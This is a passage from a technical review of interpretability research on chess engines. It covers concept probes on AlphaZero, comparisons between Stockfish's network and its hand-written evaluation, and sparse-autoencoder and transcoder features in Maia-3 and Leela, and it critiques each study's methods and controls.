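McGrath and colleagues also found a pattern in the probe's worst errors when predicting Stockfish's total score. They examined the largest 0.05% of errors, about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play it out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe had apparently found a quantity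 close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it. McGrath and colleagues add that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried.

### Which concepts scored poorly

Pawn concepts made up a disproportionate share of the failures. For example, the probes did badly at predicting how many of a player's pawns stand on the same colour squares as the player's only bishop. A few concepts scored close to zero at every depth and every stage of training.

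A low score may be due to the probe rather than the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty lowers the scores for pawn concepts because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe needs more weights to track them.

The penalty also helps explain an odd result about material. Probes could predict each side's total even from the raw input, but could predict the difference between the two totals only after AlphaZero had been trained, and more accurately from later blocks. This is odd because the totals and their difference are all weighted sums of the inputs. To count one side's material exactly, a probe needs weights of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, and 3 each for a bishop and a knight on each of 64 squares, plus 1 for a pawn on each of 48 squares. These weights add up to 1,328. With λ at 0.003, the lightest setting McGrath and colleagues used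 for numerical concepts, the penalty is about 4.

That penalty is small for a probe predicting one side's total material, which may fall from 39 points to 10 during a game, because always guessing the average would give a squared error in the tens. Predicting the difference between the two sides' totals requires weights for both, which raises the penalty to about 8. But the totals are often within a point or two of each other, so always guessing zero may give a lower sum of error and penalty than counting the pieces. By the later blocks, a few activations presumably encode the difference, as McGrath and colleagues conclude.

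Probing could underestimate how well the network detects forks even more. Suppose one channel detects knight forks perfectly, with an output of 1 on the forking knight's square and 0 elsewhere. With λ at 0.01, the lighter setting for yes-or-no concepts, a probe that starts from zero gives a square any weight only if more than 8% of the forks happen there. If such squares account for half of all forks, the probe classifies half the forks and all the other positions correctly, for an accuracy of 75% and a score of 0.5.

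The threshold also depends on the size of the activations. If the same channel had an output of 5 instead of 1, the threshold would drop from 8% to 1.6%, and the probe could cover many more squares. With the published formula, a score can therefore rise with depth partly because the activations get larger. Rescaling every block's activations to the same spread before fitting would remove this effect.

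Stockfish's term for threats depends on both which threats exist and how many points its programmers assigned to each kind. AlphaZero may detect the same threats but value them differently, which would also lower the probe's score. Results were much better for specific threats, such as a queen that can be captured, which supports this explanation, although McGrath and colleagues think the penalty may be partly responsible.

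### What AlphaZero's value depends on

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's output, McGrath and colleagues fitted a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model that imitates a network's output. It predicts AlphaZero's value from the concepts themselves and ignores the activations:

predicted value = tanh(w1·c1 + w2·c2 + … + b)

The tanh function squeezes the total into the range from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The weights were fitted separately at each checkpoint, on 100,000 positions.

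Their first version used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the piece weights, measured relative to a pawn, had settled near the textbook values. This is stronger evidence of rediscovery than Beal and Smith's piece values, because AlphaZero could have valued the pieces in ways that a simple count fits badly.

The second version used six Stockfish 8 terms, and McGrath and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the journal paper, which averages over three training runs, the weights for material and space were first distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became substantial only from about 32,000. The weight for imbalance stayed tiny. In the preprint, material starts to matter only at 16,000 steps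 and space is a late and minor term, so the early weight on space was probably small.

Mobility therefore helps to predict AlphaZero's value, even in a formula that already includes material. But mobility and space overlap, so space might have received more weight if the formula had left out mobility. KnightCap's weights have the same problem. The plots show the weights but not how closely the six terms together predicted the value. Neither version of the formula has a term for open files or forks, though mobility and threats may partly reflect them.

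Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, described a similar order from 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints, which he received before he had seen the other results. In his view, the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. The main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could better judge which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted sacrificed material and then defended successfully. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the policy also shifted quickly from spreading its probability almost evenly over the first moves to favouring standard openings.

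In Lovering and colleagues' Hex study, the full program with search began passing the tests of each pattern before the network's own move choices did. AlphaZero's network also learns from search results, so its search may have picked up mobility or forks before the network did, but nobody has run the equivalent test on AlphaZero.

### Patterns found without labels

Probes can find only what someone thought to look for. To search without a list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation. They arranged a block's activations in a table Z, with one row for each square of each position and one column for each of the 256 channels, and approximated it as

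Z ≈ Ω F, with no negative numbers in Ω or F

F contains 36 factors, each a fixed combination of channels. Ω contains the amount of each factor on each square, and these amounts were drawn on the board. Because no entry in F or Ω can be negative, factors can add to each other but not cancel. Fitting the factors on 10,000 positions for each of the 20 blocks gave 720 in total.

Some factors correspond to piece movement. One factor in the first block marks squares the player's pieces can reach by moving diagonally towards the upper right. It only covers moves of up to three squares, because three convolutions can't carry information any farther. Longer moves appear in later blocks. Another factor, in the third block, seems to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square.

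If that reading is right, summing the third-block factor over all 64 squares would give the opponent's total number of piece moves, which is close to Shannon's definition of mobility. McGrath and colleagues didn't try this. Like Stockfish 12's threats function, the factor couldn't identify forks, because it doesn't record whether the same piece attacks both targets.

Another factor appears to mark good moves, and is strong on a square where the player can capture an undefended queen. Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues checked their interpretations against 50 randomly chosen positions, but say that no interpretation is definitive without quantitative tests, ideally ones that change the input. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later searched for concepts outside human chess knowledge.

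### Two ways an accurate probe can mislead

A probe might itself compute the concept from activations that contain only the concept's components. Or it might find information that the network never uses, like the output of the open-file neuron, which the next layer multiplied by 0.

McGrath and colleagues address the first problem by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. If the probe were computing the concepts itself, it should also predict them well from an untrained network, whose random weights already produce thousands of nonlinear combinations of the inputs, but for many concepts it does not.

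The study also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere. This control is weaker than it sounds because no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels for unseen positions. The random-number probes would score zero even if the concept probes were computing every concept themselves. The control mainly guards against mistakes such as test positions leaking into the training set. Scrambling the cells of every board, as in the Hex study, is more demanding because the concept can still be predicted in principle.

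Correlations between chess features also make probing results harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions to measure which pieces tend to be on the board when a given neuron is active. One first-block neuron near e4 responds to a particular row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3, but its activity also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8. The neuron can't receive information from those corners so early in the network. The correlation arises because the row of pieces occurs mostly in certain openings, before the rooks have moved. Similarly, a probe for open files could do fairly well by detecting that players have exchanged many pawns. Comparison with the raw input would expose this shortcut, since a pawn count is a simple sum, but it wouldn't expose a shortcut based on a more complex feature.

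None of these controls deals with information that the network never uses. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation only.

### Testing the probes themselves

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects how much a concept matters to a chess program. They used Stockfish 15.1's network, which is small enough to retrain.

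They first compared types of probe on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Theirs compressed 768 piece-square inputs to 32 numbers and rebuilt them almost perfectly, so any information in the rebuilt position must also be in the 32 numbers. As training went on, the rebuilt positions showed more and more reliably whether White had a queen, but a linear probe on the narrow layer got worse at detecting it. A small neural network used as a probe tracked the improvement more closely. The falling scores for threats and imbalance in AlphaZero's later blocks could likewise mean that the information has changed form rather than disappeared, a possibility McGrath and colleagues also raise.

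Next, Pálsson and Björnsson trained six handicapped versions of the Stockfish network. For each one, they removed every training position in which a particular concept was true, which cut the data by less than 14% in every case. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal network.

| Positions removed from training | Elo lost |
| --- | --- |
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
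| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept, included because it should be irrelevant, has an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The handicapped networks also changed in sensible ways. For instance, the one trained without any examples of a lone queen valued queens about half a pawn lower.

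Probe accuracy on the normal network only roughly matched the concepts' importance. Probes detected bishop pairs and knight pairs almost equally well, although removing bishop pairs lowered Elo twice as much. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on networks that had never trained on a single example. High accuracy in those cases can't be evidence that the network learned the concept, let alone that it uses it.

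Pálsson and Björnsson then subtracted each probe's accuracy on the handicapped network from its accuracy on the normal one, and did the same with an untrained network. The table shows how each measure correlates with the Elo lost.

| Type of probe | Accuracy alone | Minus handicapped network | Minus untrained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
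| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The handicapped network was the better baseline for every type of probe. It also makes a powerful probe safer to use, because anything the probe can compute on its own should raise its accuracy on both networks and largely cancel out. But these correlations come from only six concepts, so the improvement is plausible but far from certain. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.73, and from 0.43 to 0.99 for one of 0.92.

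The untrained network wasn't a useful baseline here, possibly because of the choice of concepts. All six depend only on which pieces are present or the colours of their squares, and even random weights can preserve that information fairly well. Mobility, open files and forks depend on where pieces stand relative to one another. These concepts are less likely to be easy to read from an untrained network, so it could still be a useful baseline for them, as it seems to be in McGrath and colleagues' plots.

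Removing the positions that contain a concept from the training data would be hard for all three concepts. Every position has some mobility, so there would be nothing left to train on. Open files are so common in middlegames and endgames that removing them would distort the data. Forks are rarer, but a network could still learn about them from positions one move earlier, where the search has already found the fork and changed the score. Each removal would also require repeating AlphaZero's self-play training from the beginning.

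## Stockfish's network against its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish for a time contained both its network and the old hand-written formula, so researchers could run the two on the same positions. Pálsson and Björnsson did this in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, a year before their study of handicapped networks. They took 100,000 random positions from a dataset generated by Leela. For each, they computed the network's score, the formula's score and the values of the formula's thirteen concepts, without search.

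The comparison used Stockfish 14.1, and the developers have redesigned the network several times since. Agreement between the network and the hand-written evaluation wouldn't prove that the network had rediscovered human heuristics, because some of its training scores came from Stockfish itself.

### Fitting the concepts to both scores

Like McGrath and colleagues, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted surrogate models. Theirs were weighted sums, because Stockfish's hand-written evaluation is itself a sum of its concepts.

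The simplest surrogate used only the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece. Measured in pawns, the piece values for both evaluators were close to the textbook ones. The hand-written evaluation's values were slightly higher, especially for the queen, and the network's were slightly lower. In both, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, Pálsson (2024) infers from the network's lower values that it gives more weight to other things, such as where the pieces stand. But because the values are measured in pawns, they would also be lower if the network simply valued pawns more.

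The next surrogate used the formula's thirteen concepts. It reproduced the formula's own score almost perfectly (r² = 0.999), which confirms that the method works on a known sum. The concepts explained just under half of the variation in the network's score (r² = 0.497).

The unexplained half could come from knowledge the formula lacks, or from the same concepts combined in ways a sum can't express. It may also depend heavily on a few lopsided positions. The fit minimises squared errors, so one position where the surrogate is off by ten pawns counts as much as a hundred where it is off by one.

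### Dividing the credit between concepts

Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values to divide a surrogate's r² among its concepts, which shows how much each concept contributed. Spinnato used the same method to divide the score of one position among its pieces.

Suppose there are only two concepts, and the surrogate has these invented results:

| Concepts in the surrogate | r² |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
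| Material only | 0.40 |
| Mobility only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.44 |

Material raises r² by 0.40 if added first and by 0.34 if added after mobility, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.37. Mobility raises r² by 0.10 if added first and by 0.04 if added after material, so its Shapley value is 0.07. Mobility adds less after material because the player with more pieces usually has more moves, so material already explains part of what mobility explains. The two Shapley values add up to 0.44, the r² with both concepts included.

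Thirteen concepts can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so Pálsson and Björnsson averaged over a random sample of orderings. The middle column below, which isn't in their paper, shows each of the network's values as a share of their total.

| Concept | Network | Network, divided by total | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 0.412 | 0.550 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
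| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Rooks | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Pawns, knights, bishops and queens | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1 | 1.000 |

Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full surrogate, as they do in the two-concept example. The formula's values add up to 1.000, close to its r² of 0.999. But the network's values add up to 0.749, well above the r² of 0.497 that the paper gives for it.

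Rounding can't explain a gap of 0.25. Random sampling can't either, because the increases in r² add up to the full r² in every order. Pálsson and Björnsson may have used different positions for the two calculations, or left out extreme scores in one of them, but they mention neither in the paper. Pálsson repeats both sets of figures in the thesis without reconciling them. The network's values are therefore uncertain, though the comparisons between concepts may still be roughly right.

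The paper concludes that the network puts less weight on material than the formula does. But the concepts explain less of the network's score overall, so most of the network's values are bound to be lower. As a proportion of the total, material is almost the same for both, at 55% and 57%, and so is mobility, at 3.1% and 3.5%. King safety differs much more, with the network's proportion less than a third of the formula's. Passed pawns have more weight in the network's score, both in absolute terms and as a proportion.

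"Winnable" is hard to interpret because it rescales part of the formula's total, so its size depends on the other terms. For example, it equals −2 when it halves an endgame score of 4 pawns and −0.5 when it halves a score of 1 pawn. A surrogate may therefore use it partly as a second measure of who is ahead.

### Why a small share can hide a full-sized rule

The concepts have equal weights in the formula, but their Shapley values range from 0.001 to 0.573 because concepts that vary more from position to position get higher values. Material can reach thousands of centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and king safety hundreds, while most other terms are smaller.

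Because r² is based on squares, it exaggerates these differences. If the concepts were independent, a term that varied a quarter as much as material would have a sixteenth of material's r². That is about the ratio between mobility and material in the formula.

The formula's bonus for a rook on an open file is part of its rooks term, which accounts for only 0.009 of the variation in the formula's score. Even in a network that had copied the open-file rule exactly, the rule would account for less than 0.01 of the variation. The network's figure of 0.003 for rooks therefore doesn't show whether it has learned the rule.

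### Open files, rooks and bishop pairs

In a more direct test, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted the network's score to piece counts, several of the formula's terms and yes-or-no features such as whether White controls an open file. They left out the formula's material and imbalance terms because these overlap with the piece counts.

Other things being equal, the network gave a side a higher score if it controlled an open file, had connected rooks (rooks that defend each other), had the bishop pair, or had an opponent with doubled pawns. Each of these features raised the score by less than an extra pawn did.

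The fit that gave the open-file result also included the formula's mobility term. If the network scored rooks on open files higher only because they have more moves, that term should have absorbed most of the effect. Some of the effect could remain if the network measures mobility differently from the formula. It could also come from other advantages, since players who are already doing well tend to win control of open files. Moving a pawn on or off the rook's file, with the controls described earlier, would separate these explanations.

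Surprisingly, the fit placed the space term among the features that lower a side's score, along with doubled pawns. This may be because space overlaps with mobility, not because the network penalizes space. When two features overlap, the fit can give one too much weight and correct for it with the other.

Pálsson also notes that a surrogate of this kind detects only features that favour one side. An open file contested by both sides might greatly affect how the network evaluates the rest of the position, but if it helps White as often as Black, its average effect is about zero.

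### Reading the concepts from the first layer

Pálsson and Björnsson also probed the network for eight of the formula's terms, both in its inputs and after its first layer. They did not probe the later layers because Stockfish 14.1 had eight alternative sets of them and used one set for each position, depending on the number of pieces on the board.

Probes predicted every concept better after the first layer than from the inputs. Material scored highest, while king safety and threats scored lowest. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, but the score for space barely improved. The paper takes the rise in scores as a sign that the network had learned to represent the concepts. However, it doesn't include an untrained network for comparison, so some of the rise may not come from learning.

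The researchers then repeated the probes separately for eight phases of the game:

| Concept | How well probes predicted it |
| --- | --- |
| Material | Well in every phase |
| Winnable, passed pawns | Better as pieces left the board |
| King safety, threats | Poorly in general, but better early in the game and again with five to eight pieces left |

These changes could occur even if the network represented each concept equally well in every phase. Passed pawns probably vary more in endgames, so the probe would have a higher r² there even if its typical error stayed the same.

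The probes and the surrogate together suggest that the network treats king safety differently from the formula. The low probe score for king safety isn't enough to show this, because the formula's king-safety term is a lot to compute in one layer. The network could compute part of it in the first layer and the rest in later layers, which were not probed. But if the later layers had reproduced the formula's term, king safety should have had a larger share in the network's score.

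### Positions where the evaluators disagreed

Finally, Pálsson and Björnsson picked out positions where the network and the formula each saw a clear advantage, but for opposite sides. They looked through these by hand and published four examples, including these two:

```
   A fork on f6                An attack on White's king

8  . r . . . . k .          8  r . . . . . . .
7  . . . r . . . p          7  . . . . . p p k
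6  . . . p . . p P          6  . . . P . . . p
5  . . . P . . P .          5  . . . . . P . .
4  . . . p N p . .          4  . . . . . . P P
3  R . . . . . . .          3  q P . . . . . .
2  . P . . . . . .          2  . Q . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .          1  . . K R . . . .
   a b c d e f g h             a b c d e f g h
```

In the position on the left, White has 12 points of material and Black has 15. But White's knight can go to f6, where it checks the king and attacks the rook on d7, and no black piece can take it. Once the knight captures the rook, White leads by 12 to 10. The formula needs a search of three half-moves (the check, Black's reply and the capture) to find this, while the network favoured White without any search.

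Judging from the Stockfish 12 code, the formula counts a safe knight check here as a danger to Black's king, but then subtracts a large amount because White has no queen.

In another example, an ending with only kings and pawns, Black wins by promoting a pawn with check. Again, only the network's score favoured Black. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network can detect forks, promotions and mating attacks without search. They add that McGrath and colleagues had attributed similar abilities in AlphaZero to its learning a policy and a value together. Stockfish's network has no policy, so if it detects these tactics, a network can learn them from scores alone, although those scores can contain the results of a search, as explained earlier.

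This evidence comes from manual inspection. The paper doesn't report how many positions the evaluators disagreed on, how many of those contained forks, or how often the network was right. Choosing positions where the two disagree also leaves out every fork that both missed.

Even in the fork example, the network may have favoured White for another reason. White's pawn on h6 restricts Black's king, and White's knight and rook are well placed to attack it. An experimenter could move Black's rook from d7 to d8, where a knight on f6 wouldn't attack it, and see how much White's score falls. As a control, the experimenter could make the same rook move with White's knight too far away to reach f6. If the score fell much more with the knight on e4 than in the control, the network would probably be responding to the fork.

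The position on the right is one of two examples about king safety. The formula scores Black higher because Black's queen and rook are close to White's king. The network rates White slightly better, and the researchers agree with that rating. The other example has the colours reversed, with White attacking and the network rating Black slightly better.

The paper argues that the network must understand king safety, since otherwise it couldn't judge these attacks correctly. But the defender is ahead in material in both positions, White by two pawns in the diagram, with one of them already on d6, and Black by three in the other example. An evaluator that only counted material would also have favored the defender both times. These examples show that the formula can overrate an attack, as Pálsson and Björnsson found in their wider inspection, but not that the network judges attacks well.

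### How a good evaluator can match the formula badly

It may seem contradictory that the network could be good at threats and king safety when those are the concepts it matches worst. There is no contradiction, because the comparison measures agreement with the formula and the formula is often wrong. Suppose four kinds of position are equally common, with values in pawns:

| Position | Formula's bonus for the attack | What the attack is really worth |
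| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack that fails | 2 | 0 |
| Attack that succeeds | 2 | 6 |
| Slow attack that the formula misses | 0 | 2 |

The formula gets three of the four wrong, so a network that copied it would make the same three errors despite an r² of 1. A network that evaluated all four correctly would have an r² of only 0.17 with the formula.

The same applies to forks. In the fork position above, the knight doesn't yet attack either target, so a network that detected the fork would raise White's score even though the threats term gives no bonus for it.

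A poor match could therefore mean that the network evaluates attacks more accurately than the formula, or that attacks barely affect its score and the engine relies on the search to handle them. Stockfish became much stronger when it adopted the network, but the improvement could have come from other parts of the evaluation. An experimenter could test the two explanations by collecting positions with attacks on the king and comparing each evaluator's score with the result of a deep search. Repeating the comparison on matched positions without attacks would show whether the network is more accurate about king safety in particular or just more accurate overall.

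Pálsson suggests adjusting the formula's king-safety term until probes can predict it as well as possible from the network's activations. The adjusted term would have to use only information about king safety, or it would gradually become a copy of the whole network. If giving the same dangers new values produced a good match, the network would have learned a better-tuned version of the human rule. If not, the network may be using information about attacks that the formula leaves out.

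## Features found without a list of human concepts

McGrath and colleagues factorised AlphaZero's activations to extract patterns without a list of concepts, but this gave only 36 patterns per block. Newer methods extract thousands, which people name afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. From a list of activations x, it computes

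f = max(0, W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line encodes x as a list of feature activations f, which is usually much longer than x but mostly zeros. The second line tries to rebuild x from them. Each column of W_d has length 1 and gives the direction of one sparse feature. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty like the one McGrath and colleagues used in their probes, but applied to the feature activations instead of the weights. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

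Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP, which processes each part of the input separately. A transcoder encodes and decodes like an autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its features therefore describe a step in the calculation, rather than the activations at one point as an autoencoder's do.

The penalty affects which features training finds. Suppose a network represents "white pawn on e4" and "white knight on f3" as two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would add 2λ to the loss. A single feature for the pair, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs an activation of √2 and adds 1.41λ. If the two pieces often occur together, the autoencoder may learn a feature for the pair even though the network represents them separately. A fork is also a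 pair of attacks, so finding a fork feature is weak evidence that the network itself combines the two attacks.

### A test with known answers

Autoencoders are hard to judge because nobody has the correct list of features for a network. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two games, chess and Othello, where a program can at least check whether a feature matches some property of the board.

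The chess network was trained to continue the written moves of 16 million human games, so a match with human concepts wouldn't count as rediscovery. It received only text such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", from which it had to infer the board position. The Othello network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

The researchers defined about 1,000 properties. Most describe whether a given piece is on a given square, such as a knight on f3. About 140 are more advanced, including forks, pins, the squares the opponent attacks and the squares the player can move to. The list has no property for open files or the total number of moves.

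Their first measure, coverage, finds the best single feature for each property. A feature counts as active when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its precision is the share of its activations where the property holds, and its recall is the share of cases of the property where it is active. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the average of the best F1 scores. The second measure, board reconstruction, combines features. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature that indicated a property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the property whenever any of those features was active, and computed the F1 score of these predictions.

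| Piece positions | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Chess, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Othello | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Othello, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Linear probes scored 0.98 or 0.99, so the autoencoders missed some information. An appendix gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining why they are lower. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage in both versions. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many features detect combinations, such as a pawn on e4 with a knight on f3, so no single feature detects every knight on f3, but together they detect most of them.

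The results for forks and some other properties look different:

| Property | Linear probe | Coverage | Coverage, untrained network | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Squares the opponent attacks | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

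If forks were spread over many narrow but precise features, pooling those features should recover most forks. But an F1 score of 0.13 at 95% precision means finding only about 7% of them. The best single feature scored 0.38. It could be a narrow fork detector, with 90% precision and 24% recall, for example, or it could mostly respond to something else, with 25% precision and 80% recall. Even the probe reached only 0.68, so the network may not represent forks clearly at this layer.

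Karvonen and colleagues show a feature that detects certain pins wherever they occur, but the overall evidence for pins is weaker than this example suggests. Coverage for pins is only 0.08 higher in the trained network than in an untrained one, while coverage for forks rises from 0.07 in the untrained network to 0.38 in the trained one. Even a feature that is always active scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positions with the property, so it would score 0.25 for pins if one position in seven contained a pin.

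Karvonen and colleagues also introduced p-annealing, a training method that penalizes Σ f_i^p and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. Lowering p brings the penalty closer to a count of active features, and the method improved coverage. It also strengthens the incentive to combine features. In the pawn-and-knight example, the penalty at the end of training would be 2λ for two separate features but only 1.07λ for the combined one.

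Later studies have reused parts of this work. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, and tracked how well the best single feature detected each of 93 chess concepts. It then used some features to steer the network. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight kinds of autoencoder, including p-annealed ones, on the Othello network and tried to detect illegal moves from changes in its activations. Given one illegal and one legal move, their measure ranked the illegal one higher about 68% of the time using raw activations and 75% using the best autoencoder. They left causal tests for future work.

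### The features of Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two middle layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. Features from the first layer help predict the MLP outputs of both layers. With the outputs rescaled to a standard spread, the error was 1.6%, so the transcoder missed little of their variation. The paper also reports a sparsity of 0.90. If this means that 90% of features are inactive on a typical square, hundreds are still active there, which is a lot for a description meant to be simple.

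Maia-3 processes each square separately, so a feature's activation can be traced to a square as well as a position. This makes some features much easier to name. Of the 40 features the researchers selected in advance, 38 have captions, which fall into these groups:

| What the caption describes | Features | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack, pin or controlled square | 16 | Edge square controlled by the player's rook or queen; square where the player's knight can give check; enemy knight pinned by a bishop |
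| Where pieces stand | 7 | King on its starting square; enemy knight on the side of the board |
| A judgement of value | 6 | Bishop on a strong diagonal; vulnerable king in the corner |
| Two different things | 2 | Rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn |
| Not interpretable, or not fully | 7 | One is described as miscellaneous key squares in endgames |

Some captions fit more than one group, such as "Active player's knight, usually under attack", which is counted here as a location. The judgements are also less certain than they appear in the table, because words like "strong" may come from the caption writer. A feature for a bishop on a strong diagonal might respond to any long, clear diagonal, whether or not the bishop is useful there.

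Attack relations are the largest group in the catalogue, which includes two pins, but none of the captions mentions forks, open files or mobility. The sample is too small to contradict Monroe and colleagues' claim that Maia-3 has many features for pins and forks. If 5% of the 8,192 features detected forks, a random sample of 38 would still miss all of them about one time in seven.

The caption closest to "open file" describes a square deep in the opponent's half that two rooks, or a rook and a queen, attack together. Such squares often lie on open files, but rooks can also attack them along a rank.

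Two features from the same layer have nearly identical captions, which both describe a square that pawns of both colours control. Either the transcoder learned almost the same feature twice, or the features differ in a way the captions omit.

### Leela with sparse layers

Leela learned from self-play, so human concepts found in its network could count as rediscovery. An early attempt is Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. Poupart paired each starting position with a later one from either a good line of play or a worse one. The autoencoder had one group of features, c, that should be the same for both lines and another, d, that should differ. Training encouraged this by adding

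‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where + and − mark the two lines and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The second term is zero when no d feature is active for both.

The separation didn't work well. A probe for predicting which kind of line a position came from had an F1 score of 0.57 with the d features and 0.54 with the c features, which were supposed to contain little of this information. Poupart also presents two hand-picked features, one related to protection and one to rook threats. In the rook examples, one rook can give check and another can capture a knight, so the feature might just mark good rook moves.

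Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went much further. They studied BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers, and trained a transcoder for every MLP and a sparse substitute for every attention module. The substitute, called Lorsa, consists of features that each move a single number between squares:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

Here x_j is the list of activations on square j, w·x_j is the number the feature reads there, and A_ij is the proportion that square i takes from square j. Each term of the sum is one square's contribution. For example, one Lorsa feature is active on squares the player's knight can reach, and its activation there comes mainly from the knight's square.

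Each of the 30 substitutes has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. Every substitute explains more than 60% of the variation in the output it imitates, but some of those for attention modules in the middle layers do much worse than those for the MLPs. Lin and colleagues report this for each substitute separately, and errors could accumulate if all 30 were used together. Their causal tests avoided this problem by adding or subtracting features' contributions in the original network.

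Three chess players rated the features for consistency from 1 to 5, without knowing which type they were looking at. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own MLP neurons 2.05.

Lin and colleagues also tested the names of 21 features against written rules. These are five of them:

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
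| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares an enemy rook guards along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Threat of check from an enemy rook or queen on a half-open file | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Player's rook or queen lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The paper attributes the low recall to features that are narrower than their rules. This is plausible, since it reports three separate Lorsa features for bishop movement in different layers.

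### Changing the features in one position

The main case study is a position where White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7, with support from the bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7 because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 gave the mate a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues then intervened in several ways.

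| Change | Probability of the mating move |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop the three bishop features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of each bishop feature | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for squares guarded by a rook from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for the player's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

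The first intervention is evidence that the bishop features play a modest role. The drop to 0.7% is larger but harder to interpret, because subtracting a contribution twice reverses it instead of removing it. The three features also write to the network in nearly the same direction, so the double subtraction may cancel similar information from elsewhere.

The rook intervention makes sense in chess terms, since the queen's capture would no longer be mate if the rook guarded h7. The intervention also reduced later features related to queen attacks. But there was no control in which an unrelated feature of the same strength was copied to h7, which would show whether the effect depends on the rook or whether any similar disturbance would produce it.

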